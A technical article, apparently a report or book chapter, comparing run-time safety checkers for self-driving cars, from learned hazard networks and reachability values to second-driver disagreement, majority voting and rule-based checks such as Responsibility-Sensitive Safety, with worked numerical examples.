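The safety network reduced accidents by 30% at the start of training and by 48% in the longest stage. Many accidents remained, possibly in part because any image in which the car was on the road and facing the right way was labelled safe, even if the car was about to run off. The system also took about 70 milliseconds to respond to each image, during which the car travelled a metre. By the time the network detected danger, the safer policy may have had no room left to recover.

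The number of examples mattered too. Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a network of the same design to recognise whether the car was in its assigned lane. When trained on about 30,000 labelled frames, it classified 97% of new frames correctly, but with a fifth of the data it managed only 66%. Recognising a lane on an empty track is much easier than recognising danger in traffic.

### Learning how much room is left

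A more useful label would describe what can still happen to the car. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes this by working backwards from every failure to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. The conventional calculation uses a grid of all possible states and becomes impractical when describing a state takes more than about five numbers. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, found a way for a network to learn an approximate answer.

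Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum that engineers allow. It is negative in a failure. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin that the car will have from now on if it takes the best available actions. If s′ is the state that follows action a, then

*V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.*

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* explains that the smallest safety margin over time is a better measure of safety, because an hour of comfortable margins doesn't make up for one collision.

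The equation has a flaw as a basis for learning, which shows up when a car is parked with a margin of 4 metres. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation becomes V = min{4, V}, and every number up to 4 satisfies it. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

*V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.*

For the parked car, the only solution is now 4. In general, each update shrinks the error in the network's estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the drive continues for another step.

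Suppose a car is closing on a cyclist and engineers require a gap of at least 1 metre. Even with the hardest braking, the gap at three successive steps will be 5, 2 and 0.5 metres, after which the car and the bicycle move at the same speed. The margins are therefore 4, 1 and −0.5 metres. Without discounting, all three states have a value of −0.5, so the checker can detect at the first step that it is too late to keep the required gap. A checker that used only the present distance would calculate a margin of 4 metres at that step.

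With γ = 0.9, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

- At the third step the margin no longer changes, so the value is −0.5.
- At the second step, the value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35.
- At the first step, the value is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.35) = 0.085.

The first value is positive, so the checker would wrongly treat the state as recoverable. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation gives −0.44, which has the right sign and is close to the true value. Any error is an overestimate, because discounting mixes the present margin into the result, and the present margin is never smaller than the future minimum. A low γ therefore makes the checker miss hazards. Engineers can reduce the error by moving γ closer to 1, but the estimates then take longer to settle.

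*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discount ad hoc, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted versions change what the original value meant. The second paper proposes an equation that keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that good estimates also require many samples and that networks can lose what they learned earlier as training goes on.

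A safety value suits a checker because it fits the Simplex switching rule. The arbiter can override any action that leads to a state with a negative value, so the learned boundary replaces the recoverable region R, but without R's guarantee.

### Training a controller against an opponent

A safety value also depends on things the car can't control, such as a gust of wind or a road with less grip than expected. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) accounts for these by training two networks against each other in simulation. One is a controller that is trained to keep the vehicle safe. The other is trained to make the vehicle fail by producing disturbances within limits the designers set. The score for each simulated drive is its smallest safety margin, which the controller learns to raise and the disturbance network learns to lower.

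These two networks are adversaries, unlike NVIDIA's, and both learn from a shared third network that estimates the safety value. The researchers also keep a leaderboard of earlier versions and rank them by playing them against one another, which should help expose a controller that can beat only its latest opponent.

Because Hsu and colleagues do not trust the trained controller to guarantee safety, their safety filter tests each action the planner proposes. It simulates the vehicle taking that action for one step and then handing over to the trained controller. The filter calculates every position the vehicle could reach under any permitted disturbance. If none involves a collision, the vehicle takes the planner's action. Otherwise it follows the last escape path that passed this test.

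The researchers tested this on a simulated race car whose state consists of five numbers, few enough to calculate the worst possible disturbance exactly. Against that disturbance, the filter had no safety violations, but it was moderately more cautious than the exact solution. There were some violations when the researchers relied on the learned networks directly. The guarantee therefore comes from the conventional calculation, which needs an accurate model of the vehicle and firm limits on the disturbances. Engineers can set such limits more easily for tyre grip than for a cyclist's behaviour. *MAGICS* (2024), a successor, adds a proof that this kind of training settles on a stable solution under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the solution is safe.

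A more recent paper, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), applies learned safety values to a real car. It addresses swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road, where a swerve that clears the obstacle may still send the car into a spin. The safety margin therefore combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, and the worse of the two dominates.

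Their network learned its safety values from recordings of a real vehicle in extreme manoeuvres, which are another source of unsafe examples. The researchers then used these values as a penalty while training a driving network. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the driving network reached its goal more often than the baseline methods, with smoother manoeuvres and larger margins. The experiment supports the idea that a network can learn useful limits from extreme driving. It doesn't test how well the safety network would work as a checker, because no separate checker judged the driving network's plans on the road.

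### Redoubt

Wang and colleagues designed Redoubt as a run-time checker that examines both the scene and the plan. It connects to an existing planner and reads the planner's encoding of the scene, a list of numbers that summarises the vehicles, obstacles and road.

One part of Redoubt estimates how closely the encoding resembles those from training. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns to transform random noise into realistic encodings step by step. Running the steps backwards on a new encoding shows how likely that encoding is. The other part, trained on the automatic labels described earlier, predicts whether the plan will end in a collision or leave the drivable area. Redoubt combines both estimates with a measure of the planner's confidence and treats a plan as safe only if the scene is familiar and the predicted risk is low.

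The researchers tested Redoubt with four planners on nuPlan, which combines a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator. When the simulated traffic could react to the car, Redoubt detected an average of 90.53% of potentially unsafe cases. Two existing methods detected 65.73% and 55.29%.

However, "potentially unsafe" includes every case from a rare type of scene, even if the car drives through it without a violation. Such harmless cases contribute 10.73 of the 90.53 percentage points. Violations in rare scenes contribute 78.64 points, and violations in familiar scenes only 1.16. A checker that recognised only rare scenes could in principle score almost as well.

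The results for collisions alone are more informative. At a threshold that catches 95% of the cases in which the car causes a collision, Redoubt also flags 57.97% of the cases in which the car doesn't. The false alarm rate for leaving the drivable area is 52.78%. The existing method used for comparison had rates of 83.43% and 74.36%, so Redoubt is a clear improvement. Even so, a car that overrode more than half of its harmless plans would be of little use, and a less sensitive threshold would miss more collisions.

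This performance depends partly on the confidence of the planner that Redoubt is supposed to check. Without this input, the false alarm rate for collisions rises from 57.97% to 69.42%. An overconfident planner could therefore lower the risk score of its own bad plan.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also uses a learned checker. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a separate, AI-based validation layer in the car that checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer uses techniques that include reinforcement learning, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

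Waymo presents the layer as a reason to reject pure end-to-end driving. The company argues that engineers can't easily understand how a single network reaches a decision, so its failures are hard to explain. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that even the best AI models sometimes produce false output, and that a car can't reload the page and try again. He also said that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale where it operates.

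The argument about transparency also applies to the validation layer to the extent that it is a trained network. Its physical limits and traffic laws are easier to inspect and make it more like a rule-based checker. Thirumalai's claim about the safety standard rests on Waymo's internal experience, and neither the interview nor the blog post includes test results outsiders could examine. Axios points out that the claim also suits Waymo commercially, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record of testing.

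It is unclear how independent Waymo's onboard validation layer is. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes a large foundation model, a general-purpose network on which the company builds its other systems. The model's World Decoder component produces both the car's paths and signals for validating them. Smaller versions of the model with a similar structure run in the car, yet the post calls the onboard validation layer separate. Most likely, the layer makes its own decision but uses at least some information from the same model as the planner, so it may share the planner's blind spots.

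Waymo also has a system, the Critic, that analyses completed drives on the road and in simulation and flags undesirable behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates better alternatives and uses them to train the planner. The flagged drives would also be a good source of unsafe examples for a checker, since they come from the company's own planner and cover millions of miles a week. Neither post indicates whether Waymo uses them this way.

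Waymo also does not disclose which sensors the validation layer uses, what the car does after a rejection, or how often the layer misses a hazard or blocks a safe path. The December post reports that serious-injury crashes are more than ten times rarer than with human drivers. That comparison covers the whole system, including its lidar, radar and maps, so it does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevents.

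## The case for a second driver whose disagreement counts

Training a checker on unsafe driving requires someone to decide which examples are unsafe, and every way of deciding misses some hazards. A second driver, meaning another network trained to do the planner's own job, avoids this problem. It can learn from recordings of ordinary driving, which are plentiful, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe. Engineers run both networks in the same car and compare their outputs. If both drive well, they should usually choose similar paths, so a large difference suggests that at least one has made a mistake.

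Suppose the planner misses the cyclist in the right lane and starts to move into that lane. The second driver detects the cyclist and stays in the left lane. After three seconds the two paths are a lane's width apart, and the arbiter can treat that gap as an alarm without any information about bicycles. It doesn't need access to the inner workings of either network, so the method also suits a planner whose supplier keeps its design secret.

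### Arguing Machines

*Arguing Machines*, by Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017, later version 2019), reported an early test of this idea using a car that was already on sale. The primary system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The second driver was an end-to-end network that predicted a steering angle from changes in the view ahead over the previous second.

The training data came from 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas, or about 45 million video frames. Most frames showed the car going straight, so the researchers selected about 100,000 with a more even spread of steering angles. Autopilot was in control throughout, so the second network learned to steer by imitating it. The second network could reveal moments when Autopilot departed from its usual behaviour, but it had probably learned any mistakes that Autopilot made regularly.

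The researchers measured disagreement in three steps:

1. Limit both steering angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, then divide by 10 to put them on a scale from −1 to 1.
2. Add up the differences between the two over one second, which is 30 frames.
3. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees over the second. If Autopilot steers straight ahead while the network steers 5 degrees to the left, the total is 30 × 0.5 = 15, and the alarm sounds. A difference of 2 degrees gives a total of 6, which is too small to trigger it.

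Fridman and colleagues tested the alarm on 6,500 disengagements, some by the driver and some by Autopilot. They compared one-second windows around these moments with an equal number of windows from the rest of the driving. With a threshold of 10, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 9.6%. Subtracting this from 100% gives the paper's headline figure of 90.4%.

The 90.4% figure is an average accuracy over two equally weighted groups of windows, though the abstract presents it as the share of challenging disengagements that the system could predict. On the road, the groups are far from equal in size. The researchers counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the second after it, which total 39,000 seconds, or 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the miss rate and the false alarm rate were both about 9.6%, the alarm would sound correctly for about 35,000 seconds and falsely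 for about 141,000. False alarms would make up four-fifths of the alarm time and take up more than five minutes of every hour of driving.

Some of those alarms may have marked difficult moments that the driver chose to let Autopilot handle. But the test windows included the second after each disengagement, when a human might already have been steering, so some of the successes may not have been predictions.

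A false alarm rate like this might be acceptable for finding unusual scenes to add to the training data, which was one of the researchers' aims, but it would be far too high for a system that brakes. In their demonstration car, a Tesla Model S with an extra camera and computer, the network only displayed a warning to the driver, within 200 milliseconds. They report that it appeared to work reliably in evening rush-hour traffic, but give no counts of correct or false warnings.

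### Which differences matter

Steering angles are easy to compare, but modern planners usually produce paths, which can differ in position, timing and direction. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines several ways to measure how far a planner's path departs from a human expert's. A common measure is the average distance between the two paths at six future points, with anything over 2 metres counting as a failure. The paper objects that this mixes sideways error with differences in speed.

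The effect can be large. Suppose the six points are half a second apart, and two drivers follow the same line at 10 and 8 metres per second. They are 1 metre apart at the first point and 6 metres apart at the last, so the average is 3.5 metres, which counts as a failure even if both speeds are safe. Suppose instead that they drive at the same speed, but one drifts steadily sideways until it is 1.2 metres closer to a cyclist. The average is then 0.7 metres, which does not count as a failure.

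Measuring only the sideways distance, or only the final direction, avoids the confusion with speed but creates other difficulties. Differences in direction of more than 10 degrees are rare on straight roads and common in turns. A monitor given only the instruction to turn or go straight could therefore predict these differences fairly well, scoring 0.795, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second driver tested against this measure could appear to detect dangerous plans when it was mostly detecting turns.

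Two good drivers may also make different choices. One might pass a double-parked van while the other waits behind it, and both could be safe. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a similar problem in systems that compare the outputs of different perception software. Many differences are insignificant but can still trigger the fallback and stop the car.

### What a weaker second driver can detect

Running two full planners takes roughly twice the computing power of one, so a smaller second driver is attractive. NVIDIA's SimpleNet, the less precise copy of PlanningNet, is one example. A small network can be enough to detect gross errors, such as steering off the road.

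The second driver's own inaccuracy limits what it can detect. Suppose its path often differs from a good planner's by 0.6 metres because it is less precise. The threshold for disagreement then has to be higher than that, perhaps 0.8 metres. The arbiter will detect a swerve of 2 metres but ignore a path that runs 0.5 metres too close to a cyclist.

Hard scenes are a more serious problem. If a police officer waves traffic across a solid line, a capable planner may follow the signal while a simple second driver stays in its lane. The two then disagree strongly even though the planner is right. A small network is most likely to make such mistakes in unusual scenes, where the planner also most needs checking.

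Fridman and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker network in an image-recognition experiment, although they did not vary the size of their driving network. The primary system, ResNet-50, had an error rate of 25.2%, and the second, VGG-16, had an error rate of 29.0%. The table shows approximate results for the 50,000 test images, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | ResNet-50 correct | ResNet-50 wrong |
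|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 33,000 | 5,350 |
| Networks disagree | 4,400 | 7,250 |

The two networks disagreed on 57.6% of the stronger network's errors, so a weaker checker can be useful. On the other 5,350 errors, both networks gave the same wrong answer. More than a third of all disagreements (4,400) were false alarms, in which the weaker network was wrong and the stronger one was right.

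VGG-16 is less accurate than ResNet-50 but has about five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The experiment therefore measures the effect of lower accuracy, not of smaller size, and a network small enough to save much computing power might do worse.

If a person correctly resolved every disagreement, the error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. A car has no time to consult a person in the middle of a lane change, so although disagreement can indicate a mistake, the arbiter needs another way to decide which driver to follow. Switching to the second driver at every disagreement would be the same as always using the second driver, whose error rate is 29.0%, because the two give the same answer the rest of the time. Combining the two networks' predictions only lowered the error rate to 24.4%.

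### Primary, guardian and fallback

The traditional solution is to add a third system and take a majority vote. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed this for three sensing systems at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. If one system misses a real object or reports a "ghost" that isn't there, the other two can outvote it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also uses a vote among several AI perception systems, with simpler, non-AI software as a fallback.

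Voting works when a question has two possible answers, such as whether to brake. Questions such as which path to take or what shape the lane ahead has can have more. If one driver proposes going left, another right and the third straight on, there is no majority. Averaging the three paths could give a worse path than any of them, since averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can produce a path through it.

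Mobileye therefore gives the three systems different roles in a design it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary is a complete driving system that proposes a path. The guardian only judges whether that path is safe and feasible. The car follows the primary's path if the guardian accepts it, and otherwise follows the fallback, which is another complete driving system.

For yes-or-no decisions, the result is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the primary uses a camera, the guardian uses radar and the fallback uses lidar, and the decision is whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, they are the majority. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them, so following the lidar also means following the majority.

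For paths, there are eight possible combinations of success and failure:

| Primary's path | Guardian's decision | Fallback's path | Car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accepts, correctly | Safe | Primary | Safe |
| Safe | Accepts, correctly | Unsafe | Primary | Safe |
| Safe | Rejects, wrongly | Safe | Fallback | Safe |
| Safe | Rejects, wrongly | Unsafe | Fallback | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Rejects, correctly | Safe | Fallback | Safe |
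| Unsafe | Rejects, correctly | Unsafe | Fallback | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Accepts, wrongly | Safe | Primary | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Accepts, wrongly | Unsafe | Primary | Unsafe |

The car is unsafe only when at least two of the three parts fail. If each part fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the whole system fails is

*3p²(1 − p) + p³.*

The first term covers the three combinations with exactly two failures, and the second covers the one in which all three fail. If p is one in a thousand, the result is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than the failure probability of the primary alone. The independence assumption is strong, because a scene that confuses one driver may well confuse another.

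The calculation also gives the guardian a single error rate, although it can make two kinds of error. Let m be the probability that it accepts an unsafe path and r the probability that it rejects a safe one. If the primary and the fallback each produce an unsafe path with probability p, the system fails with probability

*pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)rp.*

Suppose p and m are one in a thousand, but the guardian is more cautious and rejects 5% of safe paths. The failure rate rises from 3 to about 52 in a million. Nearly all of the increase comes from cases where the guardian rejects a safe path and the fallback then makes a mistake. The car is still much safer than with the primary alone, but only because the fallback drives as well as the primary. If the fallback failed once in 50 times, the car would be slightly less safe with this guardian than without one.

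The formula also omits the arbiter, which has to switch between the two drivers. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a related architecture by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, with a decision system separate from the primary, monitoring and fallback systems. If the decision system failed once in a thousand times, most of the benefit of having the other three would be lost. The decision system must be much more reliable than they are, which is a good reason to keep it simple.

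Primary-Guardian-Fallback solves the problem of choosing between two drivers, but it gives up part of the second driver's original appeal, because the guardian has to judge whether a path is safe and engineers must again define danger, either in rules or in training examples. Mobileye also requires more than a low failure rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) say a system must fail no more often than human drivers and must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and that its provider should state openly where the boundary of unreasonable risk lies.

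### BMW's three sensor channels

BMW kept the majority vote by applying it to a yes-or-no question. Its Personal Pilot L3 could drive in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. As a Level 3 system, it let the driver look away from the road, but the driver had to take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW designed it for safety.

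In a simplified example, a vehicle has stopped partly across the lane. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own channel, a chain of software that tracks objects and checks whether the self-driving car is keeping a safe distance for its speed. If at least two of the three channels request emergency braking, the car brakes. The channels use neural networks, which BMW trains on independent sets of data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

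In the production system, a comfort channel combines all the sensors and normally controls the car. Each sensor channel separately calculates a safety constraint. If the car's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The comfort channel acts as the primary, and the three sensor channels together as the guardian.

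A single faulty channel can't cause an override in BMW's design, but an error in Mobileye's guardian can cause one on its own. BMW's channels also check the car's current state instead of a planned path, so the safe distance must leave enough room for the fallback to act after the car crosses the limit. Werling and colleagues include margins for sensing errors, control errors and delays.

Requiring two votes out of three is a compromise between missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose each channel misses one hazard in a thousand and raises a false alarm in one safe situation in a thousand, all independently. If any one channel could trigger braking, the car would miss only one hazard in a billion but brake falsely in about 3 of every thousand safe situations. If all three had to agree, the two rates would be reversed. With two votes, both rates are about 3 in a million.

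Werling and colleagues give a similar example in which the sensors' failure rates are not known exactly. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. A sensor with no misses may still fail later, so their method estimates the failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors fail together is then about 1.1 in 100,000. To support the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure. The numbers are illustrative, and the saving in tests assumes that the sensors fail independently.

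BMW adopts part of the second-driver idea by combining several independent views of the same road with an explicit rule about safe distances. Its sensor channels are not second drivers in the sense of *Arguing Machines*, because they don't choose a route through traffic and a difference between two paths doesn't trigger the switch.

### Production cars by late 2026

BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in November 2023 and made it available in Germany the following March, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech* (2026). The option was listed at €5,110 in Germany and needed lidar, radar, ultrasonic sensors and advanced cameras. It did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

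In March 2026, BMW confirmed that it would drop its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series because demand was too low to make a profit. The replacement is a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road and costs €1,450 in the iX3. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still developing Level 3 but still not offering it on the car. Mercedes-Benz has also dropped its Level 3 system from the updated S-Class, for technical and economic reasons, according to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*.

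BMW's decision suggests that customers won't pay much for redundant sensors, computing and validation if the car can use them only in slow motorway traffic, not that the safety design failed. The same German report lists the sensors, computing and validation among the system's costs.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's end-to-end driver and classical safety stack work more like a planner and a checker than like two equal drivers.

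## The case for a checker written as explicit rules

A rule-based checker compares each plan with conditions that engineers have written, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. It doesn't need examples of unsafe driving or a second driver, and every override has a stated reason.

Suppose the planner again proposes moving into the right lane 12 metres behind the cyclist. A rule-based checker can record the 12-metre gap and the rule's 20-metre minimum instead of a hazard score. If the override was a mistake, an engineer can check the measured gap, the speeds and the assumed braking separately.

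Rules also suit long-established software testing methods. Engineers can test a distance rule with distances just above and just below its limit, prove what follows from the rule, and rerun the same tests after every change. Editing one rule leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining a network can alter its response to any scene.

A rule doesn't inherit gaps in the planner's training data either. A minimum distance applies to an overturned trailer even if the training recordings contain none. But the car still has to detect the trailer, and the main objection to rule-based checkers starts from that requirement.

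### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of driving rules for this purpose is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It comes from the same Mobileye paper that proposed combining three sensing systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on every side, and nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it. The aim is that the car should never cause an accident. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

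- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident you can, unless that would cause another one.

The formula for following distance comes from the first rule. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. It also assumes that the rear car may accelerate during its response time and then brakes more gently than the front car.

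Let *v_r* and *v_f* be the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* the response time and *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b_r*, and the front car at no more than *b_f*. The calculation has three parts:

1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v_r ρ + ½aρ²* and reaches a speed of *v_r + aρ*.
2. It then needs *(v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r)* to stop.
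3. The front car covers *v_f² / (2b_f)* before it stops.

The rear car must not reach the point where the front car stops, so the smallest safe gap is

*d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),*

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

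Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. During the response time, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the required gap is about 43 metres, or slightly more than two seconds of driving.

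The result depends heavily on the assumptions. This table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 63 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |

If engineers assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the car will follow at 35 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car may hit it at about 8 metres per second, even though it has obeyed the rule. Assuming that every car ahead could stop instantly would avoid this, but the gaps would be too large for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

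When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". During the response time, the car may accelerate up to the acceleration limit. It must then brake at *b_r* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is too small. By induction, a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided the front car stays within the assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse.

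The checker can do this calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest limit, so a busy street adds little computing time. It also doesn't have to predict what anyone intends to do, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out, because the formula already allows for the worst case.

With the same values, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs a gap of 20 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second. This is the figure in the opening example, and it rules out an immediate lane change at a distance of 12 metres. If the car first slows to the cyclist's speed, it needs less than 7 metres, so the rule then allows the lane change if the gap hasn't shrunk below that figure.

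Mathematicians can also check the argument itself. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, refinement and testing to RSS, with separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. It assumes that a car must stop and change gear to switch between the two situations. Such a proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions, so engineers still have to measure whether a wet road allows the assumed braking.

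### Level 5 SafetyNet

Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, ran an early test of a rule-based checker in city traffic. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned planner with a rule-based layer that checks each path. This system is unrelated to NVIDIA SafetyNet, in which the checker is the learned part.

The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Its inputs were the objects that the car's perception software had detected, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route. The rule layer applied three groups of checks to each path:

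- The path had to stay within limits on acceleration, curvature and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which the engineers had found by testing the vehicle.
- It must not run a red light or a stop sign, take another road user's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- It must not overlap with the predicted position of another road user, follow too closely or leave too little time before a possible collision.

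If the path passed, the car followed it. Otherwise, the layer generated alternatives that stayed in the lane and held a speed, held a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the acceptable path closest to the planner's original.

The researchers tested the system in simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving that the planner had not trained on. Other road users could speed up or slow down in response to the car but couldn't change their paths.

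| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With rule layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92.3% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision meant coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the edge of the road. Passive behaviour meant driving more than 5 metres per second slower than the human in the recording and falling behind that driver's position. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase in passive behaviour a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

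The fall in collisions is large, but the test favours the rule layer somewhat. The layer rejects paths that lead to a predicted collision or leave too little time to avoid one, and the test counts much the same events. The result shows that the layer could usually find a better path after rejecting one, but not how the system handles dangers that neither the rules nor the test includes.

Collisions also stayed low when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that the layer makes even immature planners safe to deploy. That conclusion is too strong, since even the best version had one simulated collision about every 217 miles.

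The experiment better supports the claim that rules make overrides traceable. When the researchers examined why the layer had rejected paths, they found that the planner cut corners too closely and treated buses as if they were the size of ordinary cars. It also sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic at junctions, which they traced to artificial disturbances they had added to its training data. These faults would have been harder to identify from a hazard score alone.

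The rules also had gaps. None limited how close the car could get to the edge of its lane. In one simulated case, the planner steered the car near the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path couldn't keep a comfortable distance. A missing rule can be as dangerous as a missing training example, but in this case the engineers could identify the missing rule.

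Level 5 also tested the system over more than 150 miles of public road in San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. The rule layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. This figure doesn't separate necessary overrides from false ones, and 150 miles is too short to measure how often rare accidents occur.

### A guard that corrects single commands

Level 5's layer replaces a whole path, while other rule-based checkers keep the path and limit the resulting steering and pedal commands. Engineers often call a checker of the second kind a safety cage, because the network can output any command within fixed bounds.

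*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a recent example. "Neuro-symbolic" means the system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The guard works with an existing end-to-end planner, TransFuser v6, without retraining.

The planner's command consists of two numbers: *u*, which runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and *s*, the steering command, which also runs from −1 to 1. Four of the guard's rules set an upper limit on *u*, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. The fifth limits *s*, allowing less steering at higher speeds so that the tyres don't lose their grip.

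For a red light, the guard works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the remaining distance *d* at a braking rate *b*. It compares that speed with the car's actual speed *v*:

*limit on u = (√(2bd) − v) / c,*

where *c* converts a difference in speed into a pedal command. Results below −1 or above 1 become −1 or 1.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the stop line and travelling at 12 metres per second. With invented values of 4 metres per second squared for *b* and 5 metres per second for *c*, the highest speed from which it could stop in that distance is 8.94 metres per second. The limit on *u* is (8.94 − 12)/5, or about −0.61, so the car has to brake firmly.

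The guard then finds the allowed command closest to the planner's command *(u₀, s₀)* by minimising

*½[(u − u₀)² + (s − s₀)²].*

Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the guard moves any number that exceeds its limit back to that limit. If the planner proposes *u* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05, the guard changes the command to *u* = −0.61 and leaves the steering at 0.05. If a pedestrian rule also required *u* to be −0.8 or lower, the guard would use −0.8. If the command is within all the limits, the guard leaves it unchanged.

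This method finds the closest command, which isn't always the best way out of a dangerous situation. The guard can brake for an obstacle but can't steer around it. In one test, the planner had chosen a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car until the time limit ran out.

The obstacle rule applies only to objects within a corridor around the planned path. If it checked a simple box in front of the car instead, the car would brake for parked cars at the kerb or for oncoming traffic on a bend. The corridor narrows when the planner steers around an obstacle, so that the rule doesn't block the manoeuvre.

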